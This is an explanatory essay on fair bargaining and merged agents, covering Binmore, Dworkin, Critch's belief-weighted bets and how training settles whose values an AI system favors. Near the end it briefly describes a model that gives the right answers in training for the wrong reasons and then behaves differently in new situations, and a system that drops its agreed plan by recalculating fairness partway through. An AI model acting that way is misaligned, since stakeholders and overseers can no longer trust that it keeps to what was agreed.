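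3. They could nearly manage this with location 7 if John is Adam and location 5 if he is Eve. John would gain 30 or 28, and Oskar 20 or 18. But before the toss nothing distinguishes John from Oskar, so Oskar has no reason to accept less. Binmore assumes that two people who bargain from identical positions get identical results.
4. So John must gain as much as Oskar, and each must gain as much in one role as in the other. Adam's gain therefore has to equal Eve's, as it does at location 6, where both gain 24.

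At location 8, John and Oskar would each gain 26 on average, so the lack of an enforcer costs each of them 2.

Rawls reached a similar conclusion using maximin. Binmore thinks that was a mistake, and that Rawls would have become a utilitarian like Harsanyi if he had kept to standard decision theory. Rawls would have done better to take the strains of commitment to their logical extreme. If people will honor only agreements they don't want to reopen, equal gains follow without any special rule for choosing under uncertainty.

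#### Comparing Adam's units with Eve's

To bargain behind the veil, John must be able to say, for example, whether he would rather be Adam at location 7 or Eve at location 5. Binmore calls preferences of this kind empathetic preferences. Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a person's empathetic preferences can be represented by the rate at which that person would trade Adam's units of utility for Eve's.

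The result for location 6 assumes that John and Oskar both use a rate of one to one, and that failing to meet is equally bad in either role. If it were worse in one role, Oskar would still prefer another toss, worth 27, to being Eve at location 6 with 26. Binmore removes this difference between the roles by also requiring that nobody should want to reopen the question if they fail to agree, which means measuring both payoffs from the point of disagreement.

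Harsanyi's argument for John and Oskar using the same rate is that the same basic psychological laws shape everyone's preferences. If John had Eve's biology and life history, he would have her utility function, so comparing himself with her amounts to comparing two versions of himself. Binmore doubts that this gives people a rate they could use, and thinks they pick one up by imitating others in their culture. The paperclip and staple AIs may share neither a psychology nor a culture. They could write a rate into their agreement, but they would first have to bargain over it.

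### How equal the gains really are

The rate can also change, which makes it awkward to call Binmore's conclusion egalitarian. If Adam and Eve bargained face to face with equal bargaining power, standard bargaining theory predicts that they would choose the location with the highest product of their gains. That is location 7, where the product is 30 × 20 = 600, compared with 576 at locations 6 and 8.

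Binmore argues that if people keep facing the same options, their culture's rate will shift until a fair agreement gives them exactly what bargaining would. In the Meeting Game, this happens when three of Adam's units count the same as two of Eve's, so that Adam's gain of 30 at location 7 counts the same as Eve's gain of 20. No location has a higher weighted sum, so egalitarians and utilitarians can both recommend location 7. In Binmore's words, social evolution will eventually "leach out all moral content" from the procedure. When new options appear, fairness still matters for a while because people keep using the old rate to choose among them.

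Ślepowroński argues that Binmore's theory does not justify egalitarian policies even if it is true, and may undermine them. The rates reflect people's relative power, so they allow very unequal outcomes. Binmore also wants to apply norms for small everyday problems to large social reforms, despite warning of the dangers. He does not compare fairness with other ways of coordinating. Ślepowroński would use fairness alongside those other ways, without giving any of them priority.

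The point about power is hard to answer. A gain of 30 for Adam and 20 for Eve is equal only because people in their culture have learned to count it that way. This is less of a defect for parties deciding whether to merge, since a stronger party would reject an agreement that ignored its strength. But the result is not independent evidence that their bargain is fair.

### Moral commitment and other reasons to comply

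Harsanyi thought the parties needed no outside enforcer because they would be morally committed to keeping the agreement. Rawls relied on a natural duty. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, rejects both as inventions. In the earlier chapter he complains that Harsanyi's answer amounts to telling people they ought to comply because they ought to. Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, had already made the practical point that "to announce a commitment is not to make a commitment".

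A government could enforce the utilitarian agreement if it were all-powerful and wanted only to carry out what the people had decided. But officials have interests of their own. Binmore thinks the argument for maximising total utility fails if nobody can make them enforce the agreement.

Harsanyi criticised Rawls for imagining citizens who always act from a sense of justice. He said that whole societies do this only briefly, as in revolutions or some very popular wars. He expected a stable society to depend on a mixture of selfish and unselfish motives, with enough respect for justice to stop people from violating one another's rights. A moral commitment this modest might get Eve to location 8. It is less likely to make Karl keep the agreement when the forest is at stake, and the staple AI may have no such motive.

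Binmore's own explanation is that people comply because they deal with each other repeatedly. Vampire bats die if they fail to find blood for several nights, and a bat that has fed will sometimes share with a hungry neighbor, even an unrelated one. Bats that refuse to share risk being refused when they go hungry. Binmore suggests that human fairness began in similar arrangements for sharing food, when people really didn't know who would come home with nothing. In the original position, they must also imagine being someone else. A hunter has a reason to share today because he may be hungry tomorrow, but a party that loses a one-time merger has no later exchange to give it a reason to comply.

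The economist Robert Sugden, in comments published with Binmore's lecture, doubts that people reason this way. When two drivers meet at a crossroads and one wants to turn across the other's path, whoever arrives first goes first, and neither works out what they would have agreed to behind a veil of ignorance. Drivers follow this convention because they expect others to, and they think breaking it is unfair because others rely on it. Sugden thinks such rules spread because they are simple and easy to learn.

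Binmore replied that the same equilibrium can describe both what rational people would choose and where gradual adjustment would stop. That answers the charge that he had mixed up two theories, but it doesn't show that drivers, or anyone else, use the original position. Sugden's criticism doesn't affect the result about enforcement, since John and Oskar's reasons don't depend on how real norms evolved. It does suggest that people may also accept a lost toss because everyone around them does, but two parties to an unprecedented merger can't rely on that.

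### The agreement nobody made

So far, the parties behind the veil and their agreement are both imaginary. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought an imaginary agreement was no reason to hold anyone to its terms. *The Original Position* (Dworkin, 1973) gives the example of a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he didn't know its value. If he learns on Tuesday that it is worth far more, a court can't fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday.

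Dworkin distinguishes antecedent from actual interest, much as economists distinguish ex ante from ex post. Betting on the horse with the best odds is in a gambler's antecedent interest, even if the horse then loses. Behind the veil, location 8 is in everyone's antecedent interest, but once Eve knows who she is, it is not in her actual interest. She would have taken the gamble, but that is a poor reason to make her accept a loss when she never actually gambled.

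What someone would have agreed to sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a patient unconscious and bleeding may give a transfusion if the patient would have consented. Dworkin accepts this because the patient would have wanted it at that moment, in those circumstances. The original position, by contrast, applies a choice made in ignorance to people who now know more and object.

The same objection applies to the couple who moved to Atlanta because they would have chosen it as their fallback if they had thought about it. If Bob now says he never agreed to Atlanta, Alice has to persuade him that Atlanta is fair, and can't simply appeal to a bargain.

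### A draw between parties who did agree

Ruth and Karl actually made an agreement, and the coin toss was real. Dworkin regards an actual agreement made in advance as a powerful argument in itself, even against someone who misjudged their own interest when they signed. Karl therefore can't tell Ruth, as the owner of the painting can tell the court, that he never agreed.

Karl's consent has limits, though, because he signed partly to avoid a fight. Dworkin says a card player who accepts a rule because the others insist on it can't later plead duress, but refusing to play cards is a much milder threat than sending crews into a valley. If Ruth had been strong enough to make Karl accept a 15% chance of keeping the forest, his signature would be a weaker reason to hold him to the result.

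Rawls's condition is easier to apply to real parties than to imaginary ones, because real parties can check whether they meet it before they sign. If Karl expects to fight after a loss, he can't agree to the toss in good faith unless he first gives up the crews he would fight with.

Binmore's result applies only in part, because it assumes the loser has more power than Karl does. John and Oskar can each insist on another toss. If Karl asks for one, Ruth can refuse, and then he can only accept the dam or fight. If the Meeting Game worked this way, Eve would go to location 8, because she would get 18 there and only 2 by staying away. At eight of the ten locations, neither Adam nor Eve could gain by staying away. When a loser can fight but can't demand a new draw, the parties don't need equal gains, and it is enough to draw only for what a fight would destroy.

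If losers could insist on another toss, Ruth and Karl would have a harder problem than Adam and Eve, who can compromise on location 6. Ruth and Karl have no such compromise. Every toss between the dam and the forest leaves one of them with 0.2 when a new toss would be worth 0.6, so no agreement between them would last unless it was enforced.

Real consent is also limited to the people who gave it and the questions they settled. If Ruth's daughter inherits her claim, or a flood creates a choice the agreement doesn't mention, the merged agent has to guess what the parties would have agreed to, and Dworkin's objection applies again.

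## When the parties disagree about facts

Ruth and Karl want different things, but they agree that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. Parties to a merger may also disagree about facts, and Dai's second example from 2008 shows that this alone can stop them from merging. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each is 90% sure that it has guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they started with different beliefs. Trying a combination costs $1. Both AIs value the contents of the safe at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2.

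Acting alone, each AI would try its own guess. It thinks the guess has a 90% chance of being right, so a try is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while keeping the dollar is worth 2. If the AIs merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, that agent gives each guess a 45% chance of being right. A try is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the merged agent keeps the dollar. Each AI can foresee this and expects to do better by trying its own guess, so they refuse to merge.

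Averaging the two AIs' beliefs causes the problem. A merged agent could instead keep the two sets of beliefs separate, try both combinations, and give the contents to the AI whose guess was right. Each AI would then expect 2.7 from the merger, the same as on its own. The AI researcher Andrew Critch later proved that Pareto-optimal mergers between parties with different beliefs generally have to reward good predictions in a similar way.

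### How evidence shifts the weights

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them. Each party judges by its own beliefs whether one plan for the machine is better than another, and Critch asks which plans are Pareto-optimal by those judgments. The proof, which Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, also give, needs little more than rearranging a sum. Here it is for a machine that sees some evidence and then acts once:

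1. Party i values a plan at Eᵢ[Uᵢ], its expected utility according to its own beliefs. Since the parties can also choose between plans at random, every Pareto-optimal plan maximises w₁·E₁[U₁] + w₂·E₂[U₂] for some starting weights w₁ and w₂.
2. Let h be the evidence that the machine sees, and Pᵢ(h) the probability that party i gave it beforehand. Party i's expected utility is the sum of Pᵢ(h)·Eᵢ[Uᵢ | h] over everything the machine might see.
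3. The total in step 1 therefore splits into a separate piece for each possible h: w₁·P₁(h)·E₁[U₁ | h] + w₂·P₂(h)·E₂[U₂ | h].
4. What the machine does after seeing h affects only the piece for h. The best plan makes every piece as large as possible, so after h the machine has to count party i's utility with a weight proportional to wᵢ·Pᵢ(h).

The full theorem covers many rounds of evidence and action, and each party judges how probable the evidence is given what the machine has already done.

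Suppose Ruth gives rain tomorrow a 90% chance and Karl gives it 10%, and they start with equal weights. If it rains, each weight is multiplied by the probability that person gave to rain, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Ruth and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Karl. Rescaled to sum to 1, their new weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The dam then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 and the forest 0.28, so the merged agent builds the dam. If it stays dry, the weights are reversed and the agent protects the forest.

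If Ruth and Karl had both given rain a 90% chance, rain would have multiplied both weights by 0.9 and left them equal. Parties with the same beliefs therefore need only fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. A coin toss can't shift the weights either, because both parties give heads the same chance.

The new weights follow the same formula as Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Critch uses this likeness in the proof, imagining a hidden coin that decides both how the world works and which goals matter. Either Ruth is right about the weather and the agent should serve her, or Karl is right and it should serve him. The merged agent behaves exactly like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser that doesn't know how the coin landed. Critch treats the coin as a fiction, and acknowledges that many people think it is a mistake to mix questions of fact and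 value in this way.

Because this agent is like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser, which carries out its plans, it won't want to undo the result once it has seen the weather, unlike the mother who keeps tossing her coin.

### A bet on whose beliefs are right

The shifting weights work like a bet. Critch and Russell illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what color the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

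| How the robot weights Alice and Bob | What it does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's weight fixed below ⅓ | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Alice's weight fixed between ⅓ and ⅔ | Halves the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Alice's weight fixed above ⅔ | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| Equal weights that shift with the evidence | Gives Alice a red cake and Bob a green one | 27 | 27 |

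At a weight of exactly ⅓ or ⅔, the robot is indifferent between two of these divisions, but even if it uses the color to break the tie, one of the parties gets no more than 20. So no fixed weights can give both parties 27.

Ruth and Karl gain in the same way when the weather, instead of a coin, decides whose values win. Each is 90% sure of winning the bet on the weather, so each values it at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, compared with 0.6 for the coin.

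Once it has rained, though, Karl is no better off than if he had lost a coin toss, so he has the same reason to resist, and deterring him takes the same penalty. Critch and Russell expect such contracts to help negotiations succeed, provided the parties are still willing to keep them after the bets are settled.

A lost bet may be harder to accept than a lost coin toss, because it surprises the loser more. Suppose the agent settles the bet by reading a rain gauge, and Karl thinks there is a 10% chance of rain and a 5% chance that Ruth has rigged the gauge to show rain. If it shows rain, he should raise the chance that she rigged it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 34%. If he had suspected her just as much of rigging a coin, losing the toss would have raised that chance only to about 10%.

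The bets also continue as long as the parties make different predictions. If Ruth and Karl repeat their forecasts every day, her weight becomes 729 times his once there have been three more wet days than dry ones. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed a similar pattern in markets, where in any Pareto-optimal allocation, only people's patience and beliefs determine who keeps consuming in the long run and who ends up with nothing.

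### A test on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent of this kind. It moved across a grid with two goals, one for each party. The first party believed every move would work as intended, and the second believed one move in five would take the agent to the wrong square.

In one run, moves never slipped. The agent set off towards the second party's goal, but each successful move lowered that party's weight relative to the first's, because the second party had given success only an 80% chance while the first had been certain of it. After eight successes, the relative weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about a sixth, of its starting value, and the agent turned towards the first party's goal. In another run, where moves could slip, the first move did. The first party had given this no chance,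 so its weight fell to 0 and could never recover.

Desai and colleagues worried that losing parties might be tempted to stop cooperating. They simulated 100 continuations from each point on the agent's route, using the losing party's beliefs, to estimate what that party still expected to get. The second party's expectations stayed high until the agent changed direction, then dropped sharply. The first party's expectations collapsed after the slip. The parties were only modeled and couldn't leave, so the results show when a party would have a motive to defect, but not whether it would act on that motive.

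Reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2018, liked the idea but wanted more experiments. One pointed out that the agent knew both parties' models from the start, so it was planning rather than learning. Another doubted that people would insist on a Pareto-optimal deal, since they often prefer a fairer one, and also doubted that they could state their beliefs precisely enough. Later papers seem to have cited the theorem more than built on it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), for example, cites Critch and Russell for the point that Harsanyi's theorem requires common beliefs.

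A third reviewer thought the method would discourage cheating, since a party gains weight by predicting well. Critch was less confident and listed false reports of beliefs among the unsolved problems. Suppose Ruth and Karl fix equal starting weights, then tell the agent how likely it is to draw each suit from a deck of cards. Both know that every suit has a 25% chance. Karl says so, but Ruth claims 10% for hearts and 30% for each of the others. The agent then favors Ruth after any card except a heart, so she gets her dam three times in four. Karl can protect himself only by working out before he signs that the plan is worth 0.4 to him, which is less than a fight is worth.

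### Agreement for contradictory reasons

A more basic objection is that when parties agree only because their beliefs conflict, their agreement is not a good reason to do what they want. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen considering a duel. Each gets a utility of 1 if he wins, −5 if he dies and 0 if they call it off. Each is at least 85% sure of winning, so both prefer the duel, although their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins.

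The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a rich neighbor. Some want it because they expect it to end their traditional way of life, and the rest because they expect it to leave that way of life intact. He argues that a preference supports a policy only through the reasons behind it. These reasons conflict, so the unanimous preference is no argument for or against the bridge.

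Parties can also agree on a procedure because they disagree about the facts. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment all favor a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it, though they can't both be right.

Mongin also describes an impossibility theorem. Suppose the parties differ in both beliefs and goals, and a merged agent respects all their unanimous preferences while maximising expected utility with one set of beliefs and one utility function. Under some technical conditions, the agent must then adopt a single party's beliefs or a single party's goals. The theorem doesn't apply to Critch's agent, because it judges Ruth's interests by her forecast and Karl's by his instead of forming one set of beliefs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences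 under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to a broader class of preferences, including ones that leave some options unranked.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler escape it differently, by requiring the agent to respect unanimity only about options whose probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the agent's beliefs must then be a weighted combination of the parties' beliefs, and its utilities a weighted combination of their utilities. An agent that averages beliefs, like the one Dai's AIs refused to join, meets this requirement. Such an agent may suit a government, which can stop a duel without the duellists' consent. But parties who are free to stay apart will compare joining with what they expect to get on their own.

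The parties could still check whether a deal is more than a bet. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test in which unanimity counts only if some shared belief would make the deal attractive to everyone. The cake bet fails, because Alice prefers it to half a cake only if the chance of red is above ⅔, and Bob only if it is below ⅓. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) judge a deal under every mixture of the parties' beliefs. The cake bet fails this test too, because it always yields a total utility of 30, while halving the cake yields 40.

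Ruth and Karl's bet on rain does better. No shared forecast would make both of them prefer it to a fair coin, but any shared forecast between a 35% and 65% chance of rain would make both prefer it to fighting. Their utilities add up to 1.2 whether or not it rains, the same as with the coin and more than the 0.96 from a fight. So they have a sound reason to choose the bet over fighting, but their preference for it over the coin is spurious.

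In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch said the theorem was partly a negative result and not a recommendation, because a merged agent could exploit people's different beliefs by having them bet against each other. Critch valued Pareto-optimality mainly because a deal that wastes possible gains is more likely to leave some party worse off than if it had walked away.

#### Sharing evidence before betting

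Sometimes parties disagree only because each knows something that the other doesn't. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses such a case, a horse race. Suppose three horses ran, and one person knows that horse 1 lost while another knows that horse 2 lost. Each thinks the two remaining horses are equally likely to have won. Averaging their beliefs gives horse 3 only a 50% chance, although together they know that it won. For this reason, *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) warns that even Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's restricted rule can go against what everyone would prefer after pooling their information.

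Critch's theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished adjusting their own. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who started with the same beliefs must agree by then. Critch told Filan that real people don't start with the same beliefs, because they differ in genes and culture. For parties who still have something to learn from each other, Critch's 2017 paper suggests a trade in which one party accepts a smaller weight in return for the other's information.

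Parties who have shared everything and still disagree can limit how much they bet. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, describe circumstances in which borrowing limits or transaction costs are desirable because traders hold different beliefs. A merged agent could similarly have a minimum weight for each party. With a minimum of 0.35 for Alice and Bob, the robot would halve the cake whatever its color, and the loser of the bet would have 20 instead of nothing. The same minimum would not help Karl, because the agent would still build the dam with weights of 0.65 and 0.35. He and Ruth would have to replace the bet with a coin toss, which neither wants to do while still sure about the weather.

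## AI systems whose stakeholders' weights are set once

Ruth and Karl can bargain over how much each of them counts before their merged agent exists, but people who use a chatbot usually can't. A company builds one system that serves millions of users and affects others who don't use it, and the system's training settles whose wishes count for more when they conflict. The company rarely writes these weights down as numbers, and they stay in place until it retrains the system or revises its rules.

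### How a system comes to favor some stakeholders

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, pools many people's judgments. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Standard preference training combines all the raters' preferences into one reward model. Earlier research showed that this training follows a Borda count, in which an option gets a point each time somebody ranks it above another. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so the trained model answers red, although three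 of the five people like blue best.

Developers can also write the values down. In Constitutional AI, a model learns from feedback that an AI gives using a list of principles called a constitution. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) observe in *Living constitutions* that most work of this kind treats writing the constitution as a one-time act by the developer. In 2023, a project called Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic took part, instead let the public suggest principles and vote on them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds the results encouraging because the model trained on the public's principles performed at least as well as the ordinary one. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds little sign that developers have meaningfully adopted such methods.

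It is hard to choose the weights directly as numbers. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery company whose AI neglects some locations because it can complete more deliveries elsewhere. The engineers raise the weights on the neglected locations, and the AI starts to neglect others. The paperclip and staple AIs had the same problem with weighted sums.

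Finally, a developer could draw lots over whose values to train into a system. No developer is known to have done this for a deployed system. The procedures that OpenAI and Anthropic describe are closer to consultation. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who ranked answers to contentious prompts. They agreed about 80% of the time with rankings that an AI model derived from the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the spec, then adopted some of these, deferred others and set the rest aside.

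Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a document crucial to training the company's model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, people outside the company and several Claude models contributed to the document. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri objects that publishing such a document is no substitute for democratic authorization. In *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), Abiri proposes letting the public help draft it.

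Training can also act as an unintended lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated three people whose combined rankings form a cycle in which red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, each by two votes to one. All three colors tie under a Borda count, but the model trained in the standard way answered green every time. Random variation in training probably gave green a slightly higher reward, so the two people who preferred other colors in effect lost by chance.

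### One draw for the system or one for each answer

Suppose two equally large groups want a chatbot to handle a contested topic in opposite ways. The developer could toss a coin once and train the winner's values into the system, or the system could toss a new coin each time somebody raises the topic. Before any toss, each group has a 50% chance of getting its way in any given answer under either method. But after a single toss, the winning group gets its way in every answer until the next retraining. With a new toss each time, there is about a 96% chance that each group gets its way in 40 to 60 of the first 100 answers.

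A group that loses a single answer has little to fight over, which is an advantage. The likely drawback is that users can ask again. At 50% odds, a user needs two tries on average to get the answer they prefer, so the most persistent users would win most often. Asking again is also easier for a chatbot user, who only has to press a button, than it was for Benjamin, who had to get a signed note from his mother to argue for another toss. Repeated tosses also can't help with a one-time decision, such as whether to build a dam.

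Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers don't normally set the odds to divide influence between stakeholders, so this randomness isn't a fair draw between them.

### Fair on average or fair every time

A similar choice arises in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error and gets a separate reward for each user or goal. A user's return is the total reward that user receives over one complete run, or episode. The designer picks a fairness function f, which turns all the users' returns into one score, for example by taking the smallest return or by multiplying them. With two users whose returns are R₁ and R₂, there are two ways to apply it:

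Fairness over expected returns: f(E[R₁], E[R₂])

Fairness over realised returns: E[f(R₁, R₂)]

Here E stands for the average over all possible outcomes. Researchers call the first the scalarised expected return and the second the expected scalarised return. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that they lead to the same behavior if f is a weighted sum and significantly different behavior otherwise.

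Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether Ann or Bob gets one point, and the system then awards one more. Let f be the smaller of their two totals.

| The system's plan | Possible totals for Ann and Bob | Expected totals | Smaller expected total | Expected smaller total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favor the winner | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the second point | (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
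| Always compensate the loser | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

All three plans are equally good if fairness concerns expected returns, but compensating the loser is best if it concerns realised returns. This is the old conflict between fair chances and fair results, except that here the system can use a second point to make the results equal.

*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of behavior in a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. The version trained for fairness over realised returns consistently served both groups in each episode. The version trained for fairness over expected returns served only one group per episode, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. In one test where the taxi had already served the first group three times, the version trained on realised returns switched to the second group, while the other kept serving the first. In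 a maze task with three goals, training for fairness over realised returns produced lower average returns, but they varied much less from one episode to the next.

Which version is better depends partly on how many episodes there will be. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a patient who has only one course of treatment and so doesn't benefit from a policy that balances out over many. If a single draw permanently sets a system's weights, its stakeholders are in much the same position, because there is no later episode to make up for an unfavorable draw.

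#### When the system recalculates

In the example with Ann and Bob, suppose the second award is worth 1.2 points to whoever won the first and 1 point to the other. Favoring the winner gives each of them an expected total of 1.1 points, compared with 1 if the system compensates the loser. A system that measures fairness by expected returns therefore plans to favor the winner.

Ann wins the first point, and the system works out its best choice again. The answer depends on what it counts:

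| What the system counts | Score if Ann gets the second award | Score if Bob gets it | Score if a fair coin decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only points still to come | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Points so far and points still to come | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both people's chances from the start | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If it counts only points still to come, it tosses a coin, just as the mother did with her treat. If it adds Ann's first point, it compensates Bob. It keeps to its plan only if it also counts what Bob would have received had he won, as Machina proposed for the mother. (The last row assumes that the system would have favored Bob in that case.)

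A system that optimises for fairness over realised returns doesn't have this problem. It plans to compensate the loser, and once Ann has won the first award, giving Bob the second is still best. It is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose outcomes are the final totals. It has to keep track of who won the first award, which *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles by adding each user's running total to the information the system uses to make decisions.

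Remembering past results also creates difficulties. Fan and colleagues prove that if fairness is measured by the product of the users' returns, even getting arbitrarily close to the best plan is computationally intractable in general. The designer also has to decide how far back to count. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) suggests that a society might want to ignore how it allocated a resource ten years ago, and could use a rolling window of recent results. Under such a rule, Bob would lose his claim if the system put off compensating him for long enough.

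#### Fixed weights and impatient stakeholders

Even a weighted sum can lead a system away from its plan if its stakeholders are not equally patient. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with an agent that chooses every day between work and play. The two goals could also belong to two different people. A day of play is worth 0.5 today, but each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay reduces its value by only a tenth. With equal weights, the plans score as follows:

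| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. The next day, the same weights lead to the same choice, so it plays again. It never starts work and ends up following the worst of the four plans.

To stick to the plan, the agent has to change its weights. Pitis proves that each goal's weight must shrink at that goal's own rate, so after one day play counts for 0.5 and work for 0.9. Starting work then scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing for one more day scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. Under Critch's theorem, the weights of parties who disagree about facts also shift. So a promise to keep the weights fixed can conflict with a promise to carry out the original plan.

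### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the Borda count in preference training with a rule that sometimes uses chance. A maximal lottery assigns odds to the options so that no other option would beat it, on average, in a majority vote. Let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b, minus the number who prefer b to a. The odds p form a maximal lottery if

Σ_a p(a)·M(a, b) ≥ 0, for every option b.

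The maximal lottery's odds are also the best strategy in a game like rock, paper, scissors, where each player names an option and the player whose option the majority prefers wins by the size of that majority's margin. If one option beats every other in a head-to-head vote, the maximal lottery gives it a probability of 1. If the three colors beat each other in a circle by equal margins, each gets a probability of one-third.

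Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this by training copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons between colors. In the circular case, a training method that approximates maximal lotteries produced each color about a third of the time. With the five people from the earlier example, it produced blue almost every time, while standard training produced red. When the researchers removed green from the options, standard training also produced blue, although nobody's preference between red and blue had changed. The results match the theory, but the models only had to choose among three colors in reply to one fixed prompt, whereas the best answer in a real conversation depends heavily on context.

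The lottery gives minorities less than its name suggests. If 51% of people like one answer best, that answer gets all the probability and the other 49% get nothing. In the five-person example, the two who like red best get blue, their last choice. Standard training gave them their first choice and the other three their second, so this minority would have been better off without the lottery.

Even when a maximal lottery does randomise, its odds don't match the sizes of the groups. Suppose people rank the colors like this:

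| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice | Chance of the first choice in the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Red | Blue | Green | 30% |
| 35% | Green | Red | Blue | 50% |
| 25% | Blue | Green | Red | 20% |

The largest group gets its favorite less often than the second-largest does, because the odds depend on the margins of the head-to-head votes.

The system could instead pick one person at random for each answer and follow that person's first choice, which would give every minority a share of the answers. In the example with five people, red would come up 40% of the time and blue 60%. But a group whose wishes almost everyone else considers harmful would also get its share, and someone would have to write separate rules to exclude those answers.

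Maximal lotteries call for a new draw with each answer, so no single result permanently disappoints a group, but training still fixes the odds. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest developing a version that keeps updating the odds as people's values change, while avoiding abrupt shifts and manipulation by hostile groups.

### Who could depart from the weights

Users who never agreed to a system's weights don't break an agreement when they reject those weights. They can still do some of what Karl might do after losing the toss. A group that a chatbot serves badly can stop using it, press the developer to retrain it or build another. Beltoft and colleagues want countries to write constitutions for their own national models, using Denmark as their example, partly because these countries would otherwise inherit the leading developers' norms. Groups that can easily leave probably have more influence,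 so pressure to retrain may favor those who already have alternatives.

The operator is in a much stronger position. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes rules that have changed substantially since the first version in 2024. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Outsiders can send feedback but don't have a vote. Anthropic calls its constitution "the final authority" on its vision for Claude. An article in Lawfare leaves open whether outside reviewers will have meaningful authority to amend it.

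Neither company presents its rules as a bargain that fixes each group's weight, so changing the rules is not defection in the same sense as Ruth's refusal to pay Karl. But a change can have the same effect on a group that loses what it gained in an earlier consultation. If a developer did hold a binding draw between stakeholders, the most obvious way for it to undo the result would be to retrain the system.

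The system could also fail to follow the agreed weights even if nobody retrains it. It might recalculate what is fair halfway through, though the evidence for this risk so far comes from theory and simulations. It might also never have learned the intended weights. OpenAI says that training can lag behind the Model Spec or accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A stakeholder who sees only the system's answers may be unable to tell whether it has departed from the agreed weights or never learned them.

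### What to offer the losers

Suppose a system serves one of two groups at a time for ten years, and each year of service is worth 10 to the group that gets it. If a fair coin decides every draw and who takes the first turn, each arrangement below has an expected value of 50 for each group before any coin is flipped.

| Arrangement | Better-served group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| One draw with locked weights | 100 | 0 |
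| One draw with a floor of 20 | 80 | 20 |
| A second draw after five years | 75 on average | 25 on average |
| A new draw every year | 62 on average | 38 on average |
| Taking turns each year | 50 | 50 |

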